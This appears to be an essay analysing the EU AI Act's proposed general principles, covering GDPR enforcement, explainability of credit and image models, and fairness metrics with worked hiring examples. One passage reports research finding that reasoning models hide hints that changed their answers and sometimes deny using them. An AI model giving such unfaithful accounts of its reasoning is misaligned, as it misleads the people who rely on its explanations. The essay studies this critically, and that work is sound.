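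In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) tried to clarify ethical principles by turning them into minimum requirements for developers, while conceding that ethics has no easy yes-or-no answers and depends heavily on context. Some of their general requirements are fairly concrete, such as the requirement to label AI-generated content. Others are hardly clearer than the Parliament's principles, such as the requirements that developers include "as many vantage points as possible" in the design process and "actively advocate" for democratic principles. Although they set out to write checkable requirements, Corrêa and Mönig found this difficult where values were in dispute.

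### How the GDPR filled in a broad principle

The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that existing law already contains broad duties. Negligence law, for example, requires people to take reasonable care, and judges have worked out what that means over more than a century. This was easier because a negligence case usually starts with a particular injury, and the court can ask whether the defendant should have prevented it. A complaint that an AI system fails to benefit all human beings would not start with a particular injury.

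The GDPR is a closer comparison. Its Article 5 lists broad principles, and a company that breaches one can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One of these principles, data minimisation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A warehouse manager could not work out from that principle alone how long to keep records of an employee's work.

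The duty to design systems that protect data became more specific in 2020, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued guidelines on it. The Board advised organisations to avoid using personal data where they can, limit who has access to it, and use aggregated data if that is enough.

A later case concerned Amazon's French warehouses. *Employee monitoring* (2024), the European Data Protection Board's summary of the French regulator's decision, describes how each worker carried a scanner that recorded every item they handled. Amazon used the data to calculate indicators of speed and inactivity. One indicator flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded pauses of one to ten minutes, and a third recorded pauses of ten minutes or more.

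In December 2023 the regulator fined Amazon €32 million for several violations, including breaches of data minimisation. It held that supervisors did not need every detail from the past month to plan shifts and assess staff. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the regulator thought supervisors could spot difficulties from real-time data and a selection of the aggregated data Amazon already collected. The regulator also ruled that the three indicators were themselves illegal.

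France's highest administrative court partly disagreed in December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), the court allowed the indicators because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required. But it upheld the finding that Amazon had breached data minimisation, because the company had kept all the indicators for 31 days for various purposes without distinguishing between them. The court cut the fine to €15 million.

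A broad principle can become usable law. A warehouse company can now learn from one that it may measure pauses but should not keep every measurement for a month just in case. But Amazon waited six years for the final answer after the first inspections, which PPC Land's trade press report *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* dates to November 2019. The regulator and the court also disagreed about the indicators, which suggests that Amazon could not easily have predicted the result.

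Other large cases have taken about as long. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million over its advertising practices. A court scrapped the fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not done its analysis properly, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026), and the regulator must now reassess the case. WhatsApp has been contesting a €225 million fine since 2021, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) decided only that WhatsApp may challenge the European Data Protection Board's decision in that dispute, and sent the case back to a lower court to rule on the merits.

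Data minimisation is also easier for a court to apply than some of the AI principles, because it ties the amount of data to a purpose. A court can ask whether the company needed all that data for what it was trying to do. Several of the AI principles could work in a similar way. For instance, the phone company's customers need to know what its chatbot is bad at, and a court could judge whether the company told them enough. But a court would have no comparable way to apply "Benefit all human beings".

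### Whether AI has the institutions

The GDPR's principles were older than the GDPR itself, which took effect in 2018. A 1995 EU directive already required personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive", and national regulators had spent years applying it. The general principles article, by contrast, would have covered six subjects, most of which had little case law.

The AI Act provides some of the necessary institutions, including national authorities, the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives. The Parliament's draft would also have required the Commission and the AI Office to issue technical guidance on following the principles. However, the Legal Affairs Committee said in its 2022 opinion for the European Parliament that a lack of AI experts might make it difficult to resource the national authorities adequately, and suggested that member states consider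 supervising AI jointly.

Smuha is more pessimistic about the final Act, arguing that it leaves key regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress. If so, companies would do much of the interpreting of a broad principle, and they have an interest in reading it narrowly.

Even the Act's more specific requirements will need years of interpretation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) expects technical standards to remove only part of the uncertainty about what counts as effective oversight of a high-risk system, leaving courts to settle disputes. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that experts across the EU will have to reach a consensus on many open legal points. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the first important judgments on them will probably not come soon.

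The same regulators and judges would have had to fit a binding set of principles in with their other work. They would sensibly have started with systems that can do serious harm, such as hiring tools. The maker of a low-risk system, such as an umbrella forecaster, might have waited a decade for a ruling that helped it.

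## Do the principles apply to every kind of AI?

Even a clear principle gives the umbrella company nothing to do if the principle is irrelevant to umbrella sales. The Parliament did not explain what operators should do if a principle did not suit their system. A principle can be unsuitable in four ways.

A principle can be irrelevant to a system. Software that predicts when a wind turbine's bearings will fail works from vibration readings, so it has no personal data to protect. A principle can also be trivial, because the system meets it without anyone trying. For example, people should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone who plays chess against a computer already knows this. Some principles require quite different things of different systems. Fairness in a CV screener concerns who gets an interview, but in a weather model it might concern whether forecasts are as accurate in poor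 countries as in rich ones. Finally, a principle can be impossible to meet as worded. If AI must benefit all human beings, a CV screener cannot comply, because it helps to reject some applicants.

The table applies these labels to eight systems. Most principles have several parts, so each cell covers the part that seems most important for that system. "Different" means different from what the principle requires of systems that judge people, such as the CV screener. Several labels are debatable.

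| System | Human oversight | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Trivial: users can open the spam folder | Fits: spammers try to beat it | Fits: it processes private mail | Different: too much detail helps spammers | Different: whose honest mail it blocks | Trivial: few lasting effects |
| Turbine-maintenance predictor | Trivial: engineers decide on repairs | Fits: a missed fault can injure people | Privacy irrelevant; data quality fits | Different: engineers need the likely fault | Irrelevant: it assesses machines | Trivial: it keeps turbines running |
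| Weather model | Trivial: forecasters can overrule it | Fits: people rely on storm warnings | Privacy irrelevant; data quality fits | Different: people need margins of error | Different: accuracy across regions | Fits: energy use against better warnings |
| CV screener | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Impossible: it cannot benefit every applicant |
| Diagnostic image classifier | Fits: a doctor can check the scan | Fits: a new scanner can cause errors | Fits: it uses health data | Different: heat maps instead of reasons | Different: equal accuracy, not equal results | Fits: effects on patients and doctors |
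| Video-game opponent | Trivial: the player can quit | Trivial: errors spoil a game | Irrelevant if it keeps no player data | Trivial: players know it is a machine | Different: access for disabled players | Trivial, unless it encourages compulsive play |
| General-purpose chat model | Different: its maker cannot watch every use | Fits, but nobody can test every use | Fits: training text contains personal data | Partly impossible: its stated reasons may be wrong | Different for each task | Fits: high energy use and many users |
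| Software agent that acts online | Different: people may need to approve steps | Fits: a malicious web page can misdirect it | Fits: it can use private accounts | Different: outsiders may not know it is AI | Different for each task | Different: it affects people who never chose it |

Some versions of these systems do not count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, classify spam filters and diagnostic systems trained on labelled images as AI. They exclude a physics-based weather model, even if machine learning speeds up some of its calculations, and a chess program that searches through moves using rules that people wrote. The table assumes a weather model and a game opponent that learn from data or experience. The umbrella forecaster is a borderline case because the Commission also excludes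 "trivial predictors", such as software that predicts a shop's daily sales from an average. The umbrella company would have had to follow the principles only if its model was more sophisticated than that.

Requiring a company to consider a principle that turns out to be irrelevant does little harm. The turbine company can simply note that it holds no personal data. But it must check first, because its maintenance records might name the technicians. A manager could then use the predictions to judge whose repairs last longest, which would raise both privacy and fairness concerns. A short check for such problems may be the most useful part of a duty that covers every AI system.

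A principle causes more trouble when it demands different things of different systems. If a CV screener selects men twice as often as women, the employer should find out why. A hospital would want its breast cancer classifier to miss as few cases as possible in both men and women, but not to find cancer equally often in both, because women get it far more often. Guidance on fair hiring could therefore be harmful in a hospital, and a company can't tell this from the word "fairness" alone. The Parliament's list used the same label for tasks that need different expertise.

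The Parliament asked only for best efforts and often added the word "appropriate", so cases where an AI system cannot meet a principle are less serious than they look. Applying the transparency principle, for example, would have depended heavily on that word.

### What counts as an explanation

The Parliament wanted "appropriate traceability and explainability". If a bank refuses someone a loan, the explanation it can give the applicant depends on the kind of model it used.

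A traditional credit score is the easiest to explain. The bank awards points for facts such as years in a job and lends to anyone above a threshold. An applicant who needed 600 points and got 570 can learn that two missed payments cost 40. The points often come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability p that a borrower will default:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

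Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight the method works out from past loans. The bank then converts the weights into points. This sum is the whole model, so a list of the points fully explains the score. The weights fitted the bank's earlier customers, but the list does not show that they are fair.

The bank might get better predictions from boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number. One question might be whether the applicant earns more than €30,000. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. One tree is easy to read, but hundreds are too many to follow at once, so the bank needs a summary of them.

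One common summary is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk of default, this applicant has a 30% risk, and the model uses only income and debt. If income is added first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 16%, and debt then raises it to 30%. In the opposite order, debt raises it to 22% and income then raises it to 30%. SHAP averages the two orders, so income accounts for 7 percentage points of the extra risk and debt for 13.

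These shares always add up to the right total, but they depend on what the bank assumes about facts it has not yet added. If income is missing, the bank could fill it in using the incomes of all applicants or only those of applicants with similar debts, and get different shares. Using only similar applicants can give a share to a fact the model never uses, if that fact is correlated with one it does use. The explanation is therefore faithful to the model's calculation only under an assumption that the bank is unlikely to mention in its letter.

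Image networks are harder still to explain, because they work from pixels, which mean nothing individually to a patient. The usual explanation is a heat map of the areas that most affected the result. It might highlight part of a lung without indicating what was wrong there. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same maps, which resembled a simple outline of the image.

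Heat maps can still expose a bad system. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) found that a network could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from small metal markers in the picture. That is a warning sign if one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another. A hospital that wants to buy such a system should probably care more about the error rate on its own patients than about the heat maps.

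A large language model can generate reasons for a decision in plain sentences, which none of the other models can do. But it generates those sentences the same way as any other text, and they may not match the process that produced the decision.

Researchers often test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, it has left out the reason for the change. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test with 498 questions and six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, individual models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training methods predicted this rate better than model size did. A 2025 experiment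 that Young cites found rates of only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. The loan applicant would normally see only the final answer. The exact figures depend on the scoring, as three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

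Language models can mislead in other ways too. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint but denied seeing it. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning, never correct it there, and still reach the right answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems partly right, since an explanation can leave out one influence and describe the others accurately. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. But a model may not need written reasoning to decide on a loan. It could plausibly settle on a refusal as soon as it has processed the application and only then generate respectable reasons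 for it.

The bank can test any of these models, without relying on the model's own explanation, by changing one fact in the application, such as the postcode, and seeing whether the decision changes. For the image network, this means altering part of the picture. A bank can therefore usually provide "appropriate explainability" if the term means telling people what would have changed the result. If it means giving a true and complete account of how the model reached the result, only the points-based score clearly meets the requirement.

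### Systems without a single purpose

A general-purpose chat model can translate a recipe, rank job applicants and answer questions about medicines. Because its uses vary so much, it is hard to place in the Act's risk levels, and its maker has no single group of people whose treatment it could compare to check for unfairness.

In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, the Federation of German Industries argued against the Parliament's draft that regulating tools that have no specific purpose contradicts a risk-based approach, because the maker of a model often cannot know how people will use it. It wanted whoever sets the purpose to be responsible. Haataja and Bryson also thought that the severity of a general-purpose system's risks depends on its application. They praised the Parliament for treating a company that adapts such a system for recruitment as the provider of a high-risk system.

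The final Act splits the duties in a similar way. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), a company that builds a general model into a hiring tool takes on the high-risk requirements because it decides what the tool is for. It is less clear when a company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model.

Teichmann also notes that model makers can foresee some dangers, such as disinformation or help with writing malware, without knowing exactly how their models will be used. Not knowing the use is therefore only a partial excuse. OpenAI cannot check whether every employer uses its models fairly, but it can check whether the models give worse answers in Bulgarian than in English. A best-efforts duty could have required the language check without requiring OpenAI to check on every employer.

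The Parliament partly recognised the problem. Its amendments, published on EUR-Lex, would have required the Commission, when updating the high-risk list, to consider how autonomously a system acts and what it can do regardless of its intended purpose. But the Parliament did not explain how to apply the six principles to a system with many uses.

The principles are harder to apply to agents because agents choose some of their own steps. A small company might ask one to help fill a vacancy, expecting a job advertisement. The agent could also search for candidates online, write to five of them and ignore the rest. The company would then in effect have used a CV screener, though nobody set out to build one. The five candidates may not know that software wrote to them. Authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules in August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act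 rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but the other candidates would still not be told under those rules that an agent passed them over.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. Providers of systems with several uses will have to describe those uses consistently in all their materials, according to the law firm Gowling WLG in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. A provider could not rule out hiring in its terms of service and then advertise its agent to recruiters, according to a compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*. Another vendor's summary, *European Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI classification*, adds that several agents working towards one high-risk decision count as a single high-risk system. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk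 classification by having a person check the results, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*.

These rules should work fairly well for an agent that a vendor sells to recruiters. They are an awkward fit for the small company, which bought a general office assistant and typed one sentence. Secure Privacy warns that anyone who repurposes a general system for a use on the high-risk list becomes its provider. If that applied here, the company would owe a manufacturer's duties for software it did not build. A duty to take sensible care over how the agent chose people would suit this case much better, which is one of the better arguments for general principles.

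### Reasons to avoid the AI label

Haataja, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, and Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, thought the general principles article would backfire. They objected to it and to the proposed AI literacy duty because both extended the Act beyond high-risk systems.

They argue that because duties under the AI Act apply only to products that count as AI, each extra duty gives companies another reason to claim that their products do not. A company that succeeds escapes both unnecessary duties and useful ones, such as keeping records that let a court check a decision. Lawmakers should therefore put a demand in the Act only if it is specific to AI.

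Hiring is their main example. It changes people's lives whether software or a recruiter reads the applications, so they saw no sense in requiring a review of fundamental rights only when the employer uses AI. They admired Germany's rules on consulting workers, but pointed out that those rules cover employers' behaviour in general. They also wanted the definition of AI to be as broad as possible, because they thought anything that makes life-changing decisions needs careful checks, including Excel macros or even "steam-punk clockwork".

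Banks provide the best evidence that companies try to avoid having their systems classed as AI. In their joint statement *Understanding Credit Scoring* (January 2023), the European Banking Federation (EBF) and six other industry bodies asked lawmakers to keep credit scoring separate from AI. They had a reasonable case. The EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cites the European Central Bank's view that simple methods such as logistic regression are not risky when people supervise them.

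The lobbying seems to have partly worked. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on what counts as AI. The published guidelines list logistic regression among the excluded methods, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, says it helped bring about a narrower definition. However, the exclusion appears in a passage about improving mathematical optimisation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is still AI when it helps to make decisions about people.

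The consultancy Advisense concludes in *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) that a classic scorecard with fixed weights probably falls outside the Act, while one that is built with machine learning or updates itself probably falls within it. Two banks could therefore refuse the same person for the same reason, and only one of them would have to follow the Act. This supports Haataja and Bryson's view that the law should focus on the decision instead of the technology.

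The banks' campaign is weaker evidence against the general principles article. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so the banks were trying to avoid the Act's most demanding requirements, and they began lobbying before the lead committees adopted the article. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, estimates that compliance costs about €29,300 per system per year. The figure is only a rough guide because it probably goes back to a 2021 study for the Commission, but a bank with dozens of models would still have good reason to lobby against the requirements. If Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is right that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time, they did not remove that reason.

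### Whether a light duty is worth having

Supporters of a universal duty can reply that what counts as best efforts depends on the case. The umbrella company might need only an afternoon, mostly to note which principles are irrelevant. Few companies would deny using AI just to avoid that work, and many would rather exaggerate their use of it, because AI helps to sell products. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

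But a small duty can be a nuisance when it applies to everyone. Someone at each company has to find out about it, decide what it means and perhaps pay a lawyer to confirm that an afternoon's work is enough. The amendments that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in March show that the Commission wanted to replace even the AI literacy duty, which was simpler than the six principles, with encouragement from public authorities. If lawmakers found staff training burdensome enough to cut back, a duty to promote cultural diversity would probably have drawn more complaints.

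The better argument for applying the principles to every kind of AI is that lists of risky uses leave some out. Lawmakers overlooked nudification apps in 2024 and restricted them only in the 2026 revision, which ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. A binding duty to respect human dignity would have given authorities a legal basis to act in the meantime, and the maker of such an app would have struggled to show that it was doing its best to comply.

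Haataja and Bryson's approach would suggest a general law instead, since a fake nude does the same harm if someone makes it by hand. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women is such a law. It requires member states to criminalise publishing these images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. But the directive is aimed at the person who publishes the image. General laws like it are less effective against a company, such as the app's seller, whose product makes a harmful act easy but whose customers commit it.

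## Whether fairness can be required of a system

Computer scientists have worked harder to quantify fairness than most of the other principles. They have developed several sensible ways to measure whether a system treats two groups fairly, but one system usually cannot satisfy all of them. A law that required every kind of fairness at once would therefore be impossible to meet, but a law could require one kind, or a good reason for choosing it.

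### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a hiring tool reads applications and selects people for interview. An applicant is "suitable" if they would do the job well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several measures for comparing two groups, and three of them matter most here:

- Equal selection rates: the tool selects the same share of each group. In symbols, P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B), where P is a probability and the bar means "given".
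- Equal error rates: the tool makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects. The false-negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects.
- Equal predictive value: the people selected from each group are equally likely to be suitable. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.

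A suitable applicant probably cares most about the miss rate, while an employer cares about predictive value, because interviewing unsuitable people wastes its time.

### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N applicants and call the suitable share p, the group's base rate. The tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) suitable people and (1 − p)N × FPR unsuitable ones. By the definition of predictive value, it selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people for every suitable one. So:

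(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives the identity in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false-positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The exception is a tool that never selects an unsuitable person, because both false-positive rates are then zero.

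Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 50% of group A are suitable but only 20% of group B are, perhaps because group B has had less access to training. The tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. The identity gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. An unsuitable person from group A is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

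The employer could equalise these rates in either direction, as the last two rows of the table show.

| | Suitable, selected | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, selected | Predictive value | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at first | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B at first | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| Group B, raised to 20% | 160 | 40 | 160 | 50% | 20% |
| Group A, lowered to 5% | 100 | 400 | 25 | 80% | 5% |

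Raising group B's rate while keeping its miss rate makes the figures match, but it means interviewing an extra 120 unsuitable people and no additional suitable ones. No suitable applicant is better off, and employers may start to distrust anyone the tool selects from group B. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* uses its title phrase for cases like this, where a system improves on a chosen metric but serves the aim behind it less well. Lowering group A's rate while keeping its predictive value is worse for applicants, since the tool would reject another 300 suitable people.

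Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if the tool is as likely to select an unsuitable person as a suitable one, which makes it useless. Even a perfect tool would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, because those are their base rates.

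The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both claims correct. Because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

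The conflict is not specific to AI. A human recruiter with imperfect judgement faces the same conflict, and nobody thinks this makes it pointless to ban discrimination by recruiters. The identity is also no excuse for a bad tool, because although it limits which rates can be equal, a better tool can still reduce mistakes in both groups.

The base rates also need checking. The 20% in the example might reflect real differences in training, or managers who underrated people from group B. In the second case, a tool could appear to have equal predictive value because its maker had checked its predictions against the managers' prejudiced ratings.

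### Whether EU law can be reduced to a number

EU law bans two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height of 1.70 m for police recruits, for example, excludes far more women than men. Such a rule is legal only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

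Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that EU non-discrimination law is too contextual to build into software. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a gap must be to suggest discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about protection from unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify, and the EU's Court of Justice did not think the gap was large enough. In another case, it rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule covered all of Germany. In a third, it needed no statistics to find that a preference for job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, because this was obvious when Germany conscripted only men.

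Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is deliberate and mostly good. A developer who fixes a metric and a threshold in code would be making a decision that belongs to a court. But they worry that if the law stays this flexible, companies will choose whichever metric makes their systems look best.

They propose standardising the evidence with a statistic called conditional demographic disparity and leaving judges to interpret it. An analyst first compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones. In the example, group B makes up 800 of the 1,300 people rejected (62%) but only 200 of the 700 selected (29%). The analyst then repeats the comparison among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as holding the same certificate. If the gap disappears, the certificate accounts for it, and the court can ask whether the employer needs to require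 one.

In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tested this statistic alongside equal selection rates on three standard datasets, including COMPAS. They trained models under a fairness constraint and found that the constraint worked differently on each dataset. They concluded that an AI-assisted decision can be legally fair, depending on the case and the justification. This supports using the statistic as evidence rather than as a pass mark.

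Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, agree that the answer to what value a metric must have is usually "it depends", but they find some guidance in the case law. If a company can achieve the same aim in a less discriminatory way, it must do so, and a gap between groups is harder to justify if it deepens an existing inequality. A developer can act on both points by comparing several versions of a tool before choosing one.

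The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that some unfairness is clear without any of these measures. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Deman (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* that at least 35,000 parents suffered in the wider scandal. Weerts and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory. They add that the regulator suggested the system could instead have checked whether an applicant was Dutch, a registered EU citizen or the holder of a valid residence permit, which was closer to what the benefit rules required.

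Statistics matter more when nobody can see the cause. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated. The university then produced log-in data, and in 2023 the Institute found no discrimination by the software. The law made it fairly clear what each side had to prove, though it did not specify a metric.

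The argument from context is strong against a law that certifies a tool as fair once it reaches a set score, but much weaker against a duty to measure outcomes, explain the gaps and look for a less discriminatory alternative. A best-efforts duty of the kind the Parliament proposed could have worked this way.

### How the question changes with the system

For a hiring tool, selection rates are the easiest measure to start with, because the employer only needs to know who applied and whom the tool selected. American regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Error rates are much harder to measure, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

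A hiring tool may use past hiring decisions as a stand-in for suitability, which is risky. Amazon's experimental CV tool learned from data from years when the company had mostly hired men for technical jobs. It marked down applicants who mentioned a women's chess team or had attended a women's college. Amazon says it never used the tool. Weerts and colleagues note that a company in this position might defend its tool as accurate, but this is a poor defence when the decisions it predicts are biased.

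Unfairness can also begin before anyone applies for a job. In 2025, after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job has no rejection to complain about, and an employer that checked only its own applicants would have missed the discrimination.

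For a medical classifier, error rates are usually a better measure of fairness than predictive value. Suppose a scan reader finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, whichever group they belong to. If 10% of a group has cancer, about two-thirds of the people flagged are ill. If 1% of a group has it, only about 15% of those flagged are ill. Predictive value differs greatly between the two groups, but the classifier performs equally well in both. The hospital should tell doctors about the difference so that they order a second test before they operate.

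Some gaps in error rates can be reduced without a trade-off. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Weerts and colleagues mainly blame the small number of darker-skinned women in face datasets. A developer can collect more pictures of them without making the software worse for anyone else, so a duty to try is easy to justify.

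The three measures cannot be calculated for the wind-turbine software or the umbrella forecasts, because there are no groups of people to compare. A short check on how people use the output can still be worthwhile for systems that do not assess people, because even a system that only ranks postcodes can affect some groups much more than others. In 2016 Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery left out mainly black districts in several American cities. Amazon said it had chosen areas by factors such as the number of subscribers and the distance to a warehouse.

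### Testing language models for bias

A general-purpose language model has too many uses to have a single selection rate or error rate. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) cites researchers who apply the usual fairness measures to language models and others who argue that such models cannot be fair at all. In practice, researchers mostly use matched pairs. They give a model two texts that differ only in the person's name or sex and compare the results.

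*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The CVs had randomly assigned names that signalled sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and black men lower scores than similar white men. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on where an employer set the cut-off.

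Karvonen and Marks (2025) report a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they made the task more realistic by adding details about the company and telling the models to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black applicants over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but was unreliable here. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex kept the gap below 2.5%.

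Bias can also appear when a system is asked only to summarise information, not to make a decision. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took the care records of 617 people from a London council, swapped the sex of the person in each record, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries generated by language models. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems more directly than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. A social worker who relied on the Gemma summaries might offer a woman less help than a man with the same needs.

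These tests are good at detecting that a name matters, but they have several weaknesses. The results for black applicants are favourable in some tests and unfavourable in others, which suggests that the wording of the task has a large influence. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs. The models picked the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time, but whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. Names can suggest age or social class as well as race. And since most of these CVs are fictitious, no one can tell which applicants were suitable, so the tests cannot measure miss rates or predictive value.

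The results also go out of date quickly. By late 2026 developers had replaced all the models named here with newer ones. A model's developer can reasonably run tests like these on common uses before each release. An employer that uses the model to rank applicants should still run its own tests, with its own instructions and the kind of CVs it receives.

### Article 10 and the draft standard

Article 10 of the AI Act is the main provision on bias in high-risk systems. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The Act does not define bias, set a limit on it or name a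 fairness metric.

Meding points out that Article 10 deals with the data that go into a system, while most fairness measures concern its outputs. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only where a system keeps learning after it goes on sale and its outputs could influence its later inputs. A provider could therefore balance its data carefully and still sell a hiring tool that passes over suitable women far more often than suitable men. Other articles partly close this gap by requiring providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and to include in their technical documentation the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

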